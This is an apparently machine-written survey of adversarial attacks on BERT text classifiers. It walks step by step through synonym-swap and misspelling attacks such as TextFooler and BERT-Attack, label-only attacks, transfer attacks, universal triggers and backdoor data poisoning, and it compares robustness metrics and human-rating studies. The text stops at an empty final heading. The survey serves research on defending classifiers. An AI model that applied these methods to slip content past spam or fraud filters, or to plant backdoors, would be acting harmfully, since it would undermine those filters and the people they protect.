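# Defences for BERT text classifiers and how they hold up against rewritten inputs and trigger attacks

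## How BERT classifiers work, how they are attacked and how robustness is measured

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or one of four news topics. Many current classifiers start from BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in October 2018, or from a close relative such as RoBERTa or DistilBERT. Developers add a small output layer to the pretrained model and train both on labelled examples of their task. The resulting classifier is usually accurate on ordinary text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported in *BERT* that the smaller of their two models reached 93.5% accuracy on a benchmark of sentences from film reviews.

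That figure is a poor guide to how the classifier handles deliberately altered text. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a software library for running attacks, gives an example in which changing one word reverses the label. A BERT sentiment classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Spotless" replaces "Perfect", the classifier labels the sentence negative with 100% confidence, though any human reader would take both versions as praise. Researchers have since built many attacks of this kind and many defences against them, but they still disagree about how well the defences work.

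### From a sentence to a label

The classifier first splits the text into tokens, the units for which the model stores vectors. BERT uses WordPiece, with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The tokeniser splits the text at spaces and punctuation, then works through each word from left to right, each time taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of what remains (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, 2020). "Johanson" may become "johan" and "##son", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. If the pieces cannot cover the word, the whole word becomes one "unknown" token.

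Attackers can exploit the way a tokeniser splits words. The toy vocabulary that Song and colleagues use for demonstration contains the made-up word "abcdx" as one token. Changing the last letter to z makes the tokeniser return four pieces, and deleting the last letter instead makes it return "unknown". Typos can split English words in much the same way, so the model receives different tokens even though a reader barely notices the change.

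In the smaller model, BERT-base, each token then becomes a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text when the task involves a pair. The tokeniser also adds a special classification token, CLS, at the start of the input.

These vectors pass through 12 encoder layers (24 in BERT-large, with vectors of 1,024 numbers). In each layer a mechanism called self-attention recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, to the left and to the right, and a small network transforms the outcome. After the last layer the classifier keeps only the CLS vector, C. With K possible labels and vectors of length H, the output layer is a K × H matrix W, and the label probabilities are

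p = softmax(CWᵀ)

where softmax turns K scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability. Since every token can influence C, a single changed word anywhere in the text can shift all the probabilities at once.

The model is trained in two stages. For pretraining, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random in English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover them from the context on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence follows another. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task. The only new part is W, which for two labels in BERT-base adds 1,536 numbers to about 110 million existing ones. Fine-tuning adjusts all of them to raise the probability of the correct label on each example. Devlin and colleagues report that any of their fine-tuning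 results takes an hour or less on one of Google's Cloud TPUs. This procedure does not include altered versions of the examples, which adversarial training, one of the main defences, adds.

### Why encoders are still in use

Large language models can classify text from a prompt without fine-tuning, but BERT is still worth defending because it costs much less to run. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three fine-tuned encoders with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using macro F1, an accuracy-like score averaged over the labels. On short film-review sentences, BERT and the better prompted model tied at 94.4. The best encoder led 94.6 to 91.4 on news topics, and the best prompted model led 96.5 to 94.8 on long film reviews. Classifying a million of those long reviews cost about $25 with BERT and between $843 and $2,120 with the prompted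 models. GPT-4o was faster on the long reviews, with a median response time of 345 milliseconds, compared with 480 for BERT on two virtual processors. Newer language models may well score higher than the two tested.

Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) presented ModernBERT, a newer encoder, in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*. It accepts up to 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512. The base version scores 88.4 on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, against BERT's 84.7. It processes texts of varying length about 60% faster than BERT, but is slower on texts of exactly 512 tokens. ModernBERT also replaces BERT's WordPiece tokeniser with a different one, so a misspelling can break a word into different pieces, and attack results for BERT need to be retested on ModernBERT before they are applied to it. However, Warner and colleagues observed that working systems quite often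 still ran on the original BERT.

### Three ways to attack

What separates the attacks is when the attacker acts and what the attacker controls.

In a rewriting attack the model is already in service, and the attacker controls one input. They take a text whose label they want to change and search for an edited version that the classifier gets wrong. Morris and colleagues describe any such attack by four parts:

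- a goal, for instance any wrong label, or one particular label;
- a transformation that proposes edits, such as swapping a word for a near-synonym;
- constraints that throw out bad edits, such as a minimum similarity in meaning or a match in part of speech;
- a search method that decides which edits to try, and in what order.

In the actor example, the transformation replaced "perfect" with "spotless", and this change satisfied the constraints and met the goal at once. Edits can also be smaller or larger than a word. *Adversarial natural language processing* (Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, 2025) gives the example of changing "cat" to "c at" as a character-level edit, and "The cat sat on the mat" to "The mat was where the cat sat" as a sentence-level one.

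A universal trigger attack also targets a model that has already been trained, but the attacker only has to search once, for a fixed phrase that causes errors when added to almost any input. People who know nothing about the model can then paste the phrase into their own texts. However, this reuse makes it possible for a defender to look for a phrase that keeps turning up.

An attacker plants a trigger, or backdoor, before deployment by tampering with some of the training data or with the weights that a developer downloads and fine-tunes. For example, the attacker might add negative reviews that all contain a particular rare word and are labelled "positive". The model learns the task as usual but also learns to associate that word with "positive". Accuracy on an ordinary test set can stay high because the test set does not contain the word. A trigger can also be a phrase, a type of sentence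 structure or a writing style.

A universal trigger and a planted one can look identical from outside, because in both cases an odd phrase is followed by a wrong label, but they need different remedies. A universal trigger exploits a weakness that ordinary training left by accident, so clean data will not prevent it, whereas a planted trigger has a source that the developer might find and remove. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same main distinction. It separates evasion, which includes rewriting attacks and universal triggers, from poisoning, which includes backdoors.

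### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's parameters and compute gradients, which measure how the loss (the model's error on the correct label) responds to small changes in the input vectors. If a token has the vector e, a candidate replacement has the vector e′, and g is the gradient of the loss at e, then swapping the tokens changes the loss by roughly (e′ − e) · g. With one backward pass through the model, the attacker can therefore roughly rank every token in the vocabulary as a replacement. The estimate can be inaccurate because e′ may be far from e, so the attacker still has to run the promising candidates through the model.

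An attacker with black-box access can only submit text and see the classifier's output. If the output includes probabilities, the attacker can remove words one at a time, see which removal lowers the correct label's probability most, and focus the edits there. If the output is only a label, the attacker has much less information about which edits help until the label changes.

In a transfer attack, an attacker who cannot inspect the target model builds the altered text against their own model, then sends it to the target in the hope that both models make the same mistake. BERT's pretrained weights are public, so an attacker who guesses the task can fine-tune a fairly close stand-in. White-box attacks are generally a harsher test of a defence, but black-box and transfer attacks are more realistic for a service that keeps its weights private.

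### How researchers measure robustness

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 920 of the 1,000 texts in a test set. An attacker then alters those 920, and the classifier still labels 230 of them correctly.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Correct labels on unaltered texts, divided by all texts | 920 / 1,000 = 92% |
| Accuracy under attack | Labels still correct after the attack, divided by all texts | 230 / 1,000 = 23% |
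| Attack success rate | Correct labels that the attack overturned, divided by labels correct beforehand | 690 / 920 = 75% |

Papers divide by different numbers when they calculate the success rate, and this alone can make their results differ by several points. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, a 2020 paper on random synonym substitution, uses the definition in the table. So does *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021), because the model's ordinary mistakes would otherwise confound the result. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) divides by all the texts attempted. In the example, this gives 75% if the attacker skips the 80 texts the model already misclassified, and 69% if the count includes them. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports "adversarial accuracy",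 defined as 100 minus the success rate. That would be 25% or 31% in the example, where accuracy under attack is 23%.

Each of these numbers can also mislead when read alone. If a classifier answers "positive" to every text, no attack can change its answer. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the attack success rate is therefore 0% and accuracy under attack is 50%, more than double the figure in the table. Only the clean accuracy, also 50%, shows that the classifier is useless. A defence that makes a model less likely to change its answer can improve its scores in the same way, though to a lesser degree.

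Robustness tests also record the attacker's effort, as the share of words changed and the number of queries (times the attacker runs the model). In an example run on 200 texts, TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives a clean accuracy of 78.5% and an accuracy under attack of 14.5%, with 15.5% of the words changed and an average of 32.7 queries per successful attack. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* points out that a smaller query allowance produces a higher accuracy under attack. A defence that looks strong when the attacker is allowed 100 queries may therefore look ordinary when the limit is 10,000. The paper also notes that in 2023 the field had no established protocol for such tests.

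For triggers, the success rate is usually the share of trigger-bearing texts that receive the label the attacker wants. This rate is informative only for texts whose true label is different. Input filters, which try to catch altered text before the classifier's answer is used, are measured by their true positive rate, the share of attacks they flag, and their false positive rate, the share of ordinary texts they flag by mistake. When attacks are rare, even a filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags mostly ordinary texts. If one text in 1,000 is an attack, then out of a million texts it flags 900 attacks and 49,950 ordinary texts, so fewer than 2% of the flagged texts are attacks.

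### The datasets that recur

Most of the experiments use a handful of public English datasets:

- SST-2: single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative.
- MR: short extracts from film reviews on the site Rotten Tomatoes, also positive or negative.
- IMDB: whole film reviews, positive or negative, often several paragraphs long.
- AG News: short news items in four topics (world, sport, business, science and technology).
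- SNLI: pairs of sentences, where the label states whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

An attacker can change many more words in a long review than in a single sentence, and *Searching for an Effective Defender* gives this as the reason IMDB is harder to defend than AG News.

### What each kind of study can answer

An attack experiment tests whether a particular search, with a particular budget, finds inputs that break a particular model. If 23% of the texts survive, the true worst case is 23% or lower, since a better search might break more of them. The experiment doesn't show whether the broken texts kept their meaning, which only human ratings can settle. With "dreadful" in place of "spotless", for example, the changed label would have been correct.

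Defence experiments measure how much a filter or a change in training raises accuracy under the attacks the researchers chose. They do not show how the defence performs under an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Mathematical guarantees prove that no change within a stated set can alter the label, even in an adaptive attack, but they do not cover changes outside that set. Comparisons on shared benchmarks put models and defences under the same attacks and budgets, which is necessary to rank them fairly. Tests in applications such as misinformation and fraud detection check whether the weaknesses persist with real texts and under the limits that real attackers face.

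## Attack experiments that rewrite one input at a time

Most rewriting attacks on BERT classifiers first find the words that the label depends on most, then try replacements for those words until the label changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes TextFooler, a widely copied version. Its attacker has black-box access and can see the label probabilities.

### TextFooler step by step

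Write F_Y(X) for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label Y on the text X. TextFooler deletes each word w in turn, runs the classifier on what remains, and scores the word by the drop in that probability:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If deleting a word is enough to change the label to another label, Z, the attack adds the rise in Z's probability to the word's score. With only two labels, this rise equals the drop in the original label's probability, so the word's score doubles. The attack then sorts the words by score and discards stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

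It works down the list from the most important word. For each word it does the following:

1. It collects up to 50 near-synonyms from a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. A candidate needs a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, with a maximum of 1) above 0.7.
2. It drops candidates with a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and drops those that change the sentence too much, according to a separate model that scores similarity in meaning.
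4. It runs the classifier on each version that is left. If any version changes the label, the attack returns the one most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability most, and moves on to the next word.

The search is greedy, meaning that it never goes back to undo a replacement, so it can miss rewrites that would have worked.

The similarity check in the third step weakens the attack. On short film reviews (MR), BERT's accuracy under attack was 11.5% with the check and 6.2% without it. But the unchecked attack also made replacements like "mise" for "place", which no reader would take for a synonym. In their description of the check, Jin and colleagues compare each candidate sentence with the original, but in their pseudocode they compare it with the current version, which already contains the earlier edits. If the check follows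 the pseudocode, a text could drift far from the original in small steps that each pass.

### One review through the search

Suppose a classifier labels the review "A slow but touching film with superb acting" positive with probability 0.94. This number and all the others in the example are invented. The attack deletes each of the eight words in turn, and five of them are not stop words:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" (invented) | Importance |
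|---|---|---|
| touching | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| superb | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| acting | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| slow | 0.97 | −0.03 |

The attack starts with "touching". The part-of-speech check removes "touch" and the similarity check removes "tactile", which leaves "moving" (0.91), "poignant" (0.88) and "affecting" (0.66). None brings the probability below 0.5, so the attack keeps "affecting" and moves on to "superb". Four candidates pass the checks: "excellent" (0.69), "magnificent" (0.57), "marvellous" (0.48) and "terrific" (0.41). The last two change the label. "Terrific" lowers the probability more, but "marvellous" scores higher on similarity, so the attack returns "A slow but affecting film with marvellous acting".

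The classifier now labels an admiring review negative, with probability 0.52. The attack has changed two of the eight words and used 16 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions and seven for the candidates. Longer texts need more queries because the attack deletes each word in turn before it replaces any.

### Candidates from a language model

TextFooler uses the same list of synonyms for a word in every sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead gets its candidate replacements from BERT itself, because BERT was pretrained to predict which words fit a context.

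The ranking stage is nearly the same, except that the attack replaces each word with BERT's mask token rather than deleting it, and considers only a set share of the top-ranked words. It then feeds the whole sentence, unmasked, into a pretrained BERT and takes the most likely tokens at each position. Leaving the original words in place keeps the predictions closer to their meaning. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", the model would be just as likely to predict "dog". For a word that the tokeniser splits into several pieces, the attack tries combinations of pieces and keeps those that the language model scores as most likely.

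The attack gets candidates for every position from one pass through the model, and it does not run a part-of-speech tagger or sentence encoder on each attempt. On IMDB it took 16 seconds per review, compared with 42 for TextFooler. Some of its edits are tiny. In one long negative review, changing only "story" to "plot" made the classifier label the review positive.

This method's weakness is that a word can fit the context without being a synonym. In the invented review above, "boring" fits in place of "touching". Li and colleagues therefore use a dictionary to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks, though they concede that some antonyms and irrelevant words still get through. When that happens, the classifier's new label may be correct. Shaw and colleagues make this mistake in their survey, where the example of a meaning-preserving word attack changes "The product is excellent" to "The product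 is terrible".

### Misspellings

Spammers have long misspelt words to get past filters. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) measured how the same trick affects BERT. The attack could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add a letter, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. It had to leave the first and last letters of a word in place, and it could not change stop words or words of fewer than four letters.

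BERT was fine-tuned on single sentences from film reviews. The attack then tried the permitted edits on each sentence until one changed the classifier's label. One edit per sentence cut accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. To add a second edit, the attack kept the single edit that had hurt the classifier most and tried the permitted edits on the remaining words. Accuracy fell to 24.6%, about half of what guessing would achieve.

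In one example, the classifier gets "A triumph, relentless and beuatiful in its downbeat darkness" wrong. "Beautiful" is a common word, which BERT can treat as one token with a vector that training has associated with praise. "Beuatiful" is not in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser splits it into fragments, perhaps "be", "##ua", "##ti" and "##ful". These fragments occur in many unrelated words, so they are little help in judging whether a film is good.

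Pruthi and colleagues found that misspellings reduced BERT's accuracy more than that of a whole-word classifier, even though some of the fragments BERT receives are still informative. A whole-word classifier turns almost every misspelling of "beautiful" into the same "unknown" token, so the attacker has little to choose from. BERT receives different tokens for different misspellings, so the attacker can pick the most damaging one. After one edit, the accuracy of the whole-word model they tested fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, which took it from 11 points below BERT to 13 points above it.

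Additions do more harm than swaps partly because an attacker has more of them to choose from. "Beautiful" allows six swaps and seven drops under these rules, but up to 208 additions, since any of 26 letters can go in any of eight gaps. BERT's accuracy was 64.1% under swaps alone and 46.2% under additions alone. Both figures are worst cases for a classifier with no spelling correction in front of it. A sentence with ten words like "beautiful" has more than 2,000 possible edits, and Pruthi and colleagues note that a real attacker may only be able to try a few.

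### How far accuracy falls

The table gives the results for BERT-base. The TextFooler figures come from Jin and colleagues, the BERT-Attack figures from Li and colleagues, and the misspelling figures from Pruthi and colleagues. The two word-level studies each attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset.

| Attack | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
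| TextFooler | MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| TextFooler | AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| BERT-Attack | AG News | 94.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| TextFooler | IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| TextFooler | SNLI (second sentence) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| BERT-Attack | SNLI (second sentence) | 89.4% | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |
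| One misspelling | SST-2 | 90.3% | 45.8% | One word | Not reported |
| Two misspellings | SST-2 | 90.3% | 24.6% | Two words | Not reported |

Changing a few words can make BERT mislabel most of the texts it originally labels correctly. BERT-Attack needs fewer edits and fewer queries than TextFooler wherever the table reports figures for both, though TextFooler leaves BERT with lower accuracy on SNLI. The percentages of words changed look smallest on IMDB because the reviews are long. They average 215 words, so 6.1% is about 13 words.

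BERT held up better than the models it replaced. On IMDB, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 13.6% and an older recurrent network's to 0.3%.

All these figures count a changed label as the classifier's mistake, whether or not readers would accept the rewrite.

### Searched edits and fixed noise

TextFooler does much more damage when it picks which words to change by importance. When Jin and colleagues had it change the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on MR, compared with 11.5% under the full attack, and 80.8% on AG News, compared with 12.5%. The random version still searched for the most harmful synonym of each word, so choosing the synonyms at random too would probably do less damage.

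Li and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they randomised the order in which the attack changed words. On MNLI, a set of sentence pairs like SNLI but from more varied sources, accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 20.2%, but the random version also changed more words (12.2% compared with 8.8%). The two studies probably differ because an attacker who is free to keep editing can make up for a poor choice of words by changing more of them.

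In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) tested edits made without any search. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to detect spam in text messages, and it labelled 98.75% of 558 test messages correctly. They then edited a few spam messages in a fixed order, replacing letters with digits, as in "netw0rk cust0mer", then adding extra spaces, then adding a harmless closing phrase such as "Thanks for your time." None of the messages shown went from "spam" to "not spam". After the odd characters were added, the classifier caught one spam message it had originally missed.

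This result is compatible with the misspelling experiment, in which similar edits halved BERT's accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues searched for the edit that worked, while Hummel and colleagues used the same procedure every time. Text messages that advertise prizes may also contain more signs of spam than a film review contains signs of praise. Hummel and colleagues do not claim that the filter is robust, but their study suggests that a quick test with a few hand-made typos can make a classifier look much safer than it is.

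### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Newer encoders have not reliably resisted these attacks. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, ran a greedy synonym attack on DistilBERT and on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. On IMDB, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against DistilBERT and 70% against DeBERTa. But DeBERTa lost this advantage on Yelp, a customer review dataset, where the attack succeeded against it 95% of the time.

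Their main aim was to save queries. Their best method deletes whole sentences rather than individual words to find the sentence that matters most, then looks for the important words inside it. This reduced the average number of queries for DistilBERT on IMDB by 15%, from 425 to 362, with a success rate of 98%. These averages only include successful attacks, so they leave out the queries used in failed ones.

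One of the strongest recent results comes from *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains an attacker against a particular target classifier. The attacker is a BERT model that proposes replacement tokens. During training it replaces tokens at random positions and receives a reward equal to the drop in the target's probability for the correct label, so it learns which tokens tend to lower that probability. At attack time it ranks the words by the effect of deleting each one, as TextFooler does, and changes up to three tokens.

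BERT's accuracy fell to 2.0% on SNLI and to 0.9% and 0.8% on the two test sets of MNLI, with an average of 13 to 16 queries. Three things make this less alarming than it sounds:

- The query count leaves out training. The attacker needs to practise on the target, or on a copy of it, before the first attack.
- The attack has no grammar check, and in the chosen setting the training reward gives no weight to similarity in meaning. One successful edit replaced the full stop after "people" with a "g", which produced "peopleg".
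- The attacked sentences are very short, about ten words on average, so there is little to rank. TextFooler also needed only 60 queries on SNLI, but over 1,000 on IMDB.

Training also contributed less than the headline suggests, because the same attack with an untrained BERT already cut accuracy to between 2.1% and 5.7%. Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with other attacks from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether theirs is the strongest.

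### How many queries a real attacker gets

A spammer who submits hundreds of near-identical messages to one service is likely to be noticed, and many services don't show probabilities. *SEP-Attack* (2026) argues that query-based attacks in general succeed often but need more queries than an attacker can easily get in practice.

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic limit in *PivotAttack*, where the attacker sees only the label and has 100 queries per text. Their method looks for a small set of words that keeps the label unchanged when other words are masked at random, then replaces the words in that set with synonyms. Against BERT it succeeded on 47.5% of short film reviews (MR), 30.6% of SST-2 sentences and only 9.7% of Yelp reviews. TextFooler, with access to probabilities and an average of 166 queries, changed about 87% of BERT's correct labels on MR. Seven other label-only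 attacks mostly did worse than PivotAttack under the same limit, but one of them matched it on Yelp and beat it on another dataset, 16.3% to 15.5%.

The number of queries an attack is allowed matters a great deal. LeapAttack, an older label-only method, succeeded on 24.4% of SNLI pairs when Liang and colleagues gave it 100 queries. Chen and colleagues list it as leaving BERT with 1.3% accuracy when allowed 1,000 queries. The comparison is rough because the experimental set-ups differ, but the gap is large. Hiding a service's probabilities and limiting repeated attempts can therefore make these attacks considerably harder, although the model's underlying errors remain and could be found another way.

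A transfer attack uses texts built to fool one model against another, without querying the second model while building them. How well this works depends on the task. Li and colleagues tested texts built to fool BERT-base on BERT-large, and vice versa. The second model still labelled 71% to 86% of them correctly on IMDB, but only 43% to 45% on MNLI.

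## Human ratings of whether attacks preserve meaning

A changed label should count as the classifier's mistake only if a person would still give the rewritten text its original label. The attacks cannot check this, so they rely on similarity scores, which can be inaccurate.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review that praises "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue". TextFooler replaced "powerful" with "pompous" and "intrigue" with "plots", and BERT's label went from positive (99.1% confidence) to negative (59.2%). The change to "pompous" turns the praise into an insult, so most readers would probably now call the review negative too. If so, BERT was right both times, and the experiment counted its second answer as a failure.

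Attack papers often have people check their rewrites. Jin and colleagues claim that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label people would choose. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, make similar claims for an attack that rewrites text using a genetic algorithm. But these checks were small. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, count two participants for TextFooler, three for BERT-Attack and 20 for the genetic attack.

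### Three larger studies

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful rewrites for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each one to ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers saw the rewrite beside its original, with the changes highlighted, and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 ("agree"). On average, only about five of the ten workers picked the most common answer. In a second test, on short film reviews, workers saw one text at a time and guessed whether a computer had altered it. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

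Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) studied single swaps instead of whole texts in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They collected 100 swaps from each of four attacks on BERT, showed each swap with a few words of context, and asked five workers whether it preserved the meaning of the fragment. TextFooler did best, with 24% of its swaps averaging "somewhat agree" or better, compared with 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE, which also takes its candidates from BERT.

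Since an attack usually swaps several words, Hauser and colleagues then estimated how often every swap in a text would pass. If a share q of swaps is valid and the attack changes i words, the chance that all of them are valid is

qⁱ

With q = 0.24, this is 24% for one swap, 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, the paper estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes and 1% of BAE's were valid. Its headline claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these estimates.

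The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues concede that they aren't, but argue that the true share of valid attacks is probably even lower, partly because readers are harder to satisfy when they see several changes. The share could also be higher than the formula predicts if good swaps cluster in certain texts, such as those full of words with exact synonyms, because more texts would then contain only good swaps. If every text had either all good swaps or all bad ones, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. The 4% is a rough estimate because nobody rated the whole texts.

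Dyrmishi and colleagues tested most directly what attack experiments assume, that people would still give a rewritten text its original label. They recruited 378 people and used nine attacks on DistilBERT sentiment classifiers, with texts of up to 50 words. In the first part of the questionnaire, each participant read ten texts one at a time, five of them rewritten, and labelled each one positive or negative without seeing any rewrite's original. They gave the expected label to 71.9% of the rewritten texts and 88.8% of the untouched ones. The paper emphasises that participants mislabelled 28% of the rewrites, but they also mislabelled 11% of the untouched texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points.

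The figure was 85.9% for TextFooler, not significantly below that for the originals. It was 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 55.4% for BAE and a similar attack called CLARE, the latter figure being little better than chance. Participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the rewritten texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

| Study | What raters saw | What they judged | Result for TextFooler |
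|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Both texts, changes highlighted | Whether the meaning is preserved, 1 to 5 | Average of 3.28 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Two short fragments, one swap highlighted | Whether the meaning is preserved, 1 to 7 | 24% of swaps at "somewhat agree" or better |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | The rewritten text alone | Positive or negative | 85.9% given the old label |

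TextFooler's estimated 4% and its measured 85.9% are compatible, because a rewrite can lose some of its meaning and still keep its label. In another of Morris and colleagues' examples, TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just" in the review "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". The sentence no longer makes the same complaint, but many readers would still call it negative because of "ho-hum". BERT switched to positive with 99.8% confidence. Workers could fairly say that this rewrite changes the meaning and still label it negative, which would make BERT's prediction a mistake. The label is the better test for counting a classifier's errors.

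Small changes in the question's wording also affect the ratings. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meaning differs. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence. The researchers then added a note explaining the question.

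### The same attacks under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues used their ratings to reset TextFooler's limits. They raised the minimum similarity until workers on average agreed that the meaning was preserved, which led to 0.9 for a pair of swapped words and 0.98 for the whole passage. They also added a grammar checker. The search itself stayed the same, but its success rate against BERT collapsed:

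| Dataset | Success with TextFooler's limits | Success with stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On the three review datasets, the average rating for meaning rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18. Workers could now pick out altered film reviews only 58.8% of the time.

The limit on word similarity reduced the attack's success rate the most. Removing it brought the success rate on MR back up to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% for removing the passage limit and 11.6% for removing the grammar check. A more thorough search made little difference. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of MR reviews under the same strict limits, although it used an average of 4,432 queries instead of 27.

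Hauser and colleagues confirm that TextFooler checks each new version only against the previous one, as in its pseudocode. When they compared each version with the original instead, without changing the thresholds, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the thresholds to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences further reduced it to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.

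Both groups give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.5, lower than the 0.7 in Jin and colleagues' paper. The replacement words in the rewrites they criticise may therefore be less similar to the originals than the paper describes.

### Whether BERT is robust after all

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest, because most successful attacks depend on replacements that change the meaning. Morris and colleagues make the narrower claim that, when changes have to preserve meaning and grammar, models are "relatively robust" to the synonym attacks of the time. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a separate evaluation, supports part of this case. It reports that most of the attacks it tested fooled their target classifiers, but that the resulting text was often unnatural and often no longer matched its original label.

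The main objection to these limits is that many attackers don't need rewrites that meet them. Morris and colleagues themselves give the example of someone who uploads a pirated PDF for readers who know that the file has been altered and don't care. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) challenge the requirement that an attack must go unnoticed. They propose that security research start instead from their own benchmark, Advbench, on which they report that their attack method has more practical value.

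Dyrmishi and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that fake news and phishing emails have to convince a human reader, so a message full of odd words fails even if it gets past the filter. Each position seems right for some kinds of text. A phishing email that imitates a bank has to look natural, but an insult only has to be understood, and an advertisement for illegal goods may reach buyers who expect strange spelling. For insults and such advertisements, it matters a great deal that TextFooler's rewrites mostly keep their label, and hardly at all that people suspect 60% of rewrites.

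BERT's accuracy under attack depends heavily on which rewrites count as valid. TextFooler cut its accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%. If 14.1% of the rewrites changed the correct label, the upper limit suggested by the ratings Dyrmishi and colleagues collected, BERT was right about those, and its accuracy should be about 22%. If only rewrites within the strict limits of Morris and colleagues count, it should be about 77%. These estimates are only approximate because they combine different studies, and the label ratings come from attacks on DistilBERT. The gap between the two estimates is much larger than the differences between most of the attacks.

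Even at 77%, some of the remaining failures are hard to excuse. One negative review in the strict test begins "Skip the film", and changing "film" to "films" was enough to make BERT label it positive. A success rate of 5% to 15% can also be enough for a spammer with many messages, who only needs to send the ones that get through. The true share of valid attacks may be higher than that, since Hauser and colleagues found that the strict limits exclude some swaps that their workers accepted. But some of the rewrites that passed the limits may still be bad, since their average rating was about 4.

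The argument for robustness also leaves out misspellings. Dyrmishi and colleagues excluded them because readers notice them easily and a spelling checker can often undo them. But a reader can notice "beuatiful" and still understand it, and one misspelling per sentence was enough to halve BERT's accuracy. The evidence supports the claim that BERT resists most synonym swaps that preserve the full meaning. It does not support the broader claim in the title *BERT is Robust!*

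Rating studies cannot show how often people send such texts to a deployed classifier. That would require records from the services themselves. Raters may also read differently from ordinary users. Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants about computer-altered text beforehand, which may explain why participants suspected a fifth of the unaltered reviews. Someone scrolling through messages might notice less, but might also give up on a garbled sentence that a paid rater would work out. The study covers only short English reviews, so its figures may not hold for news articles or other languages.

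### Rewrites by large language models

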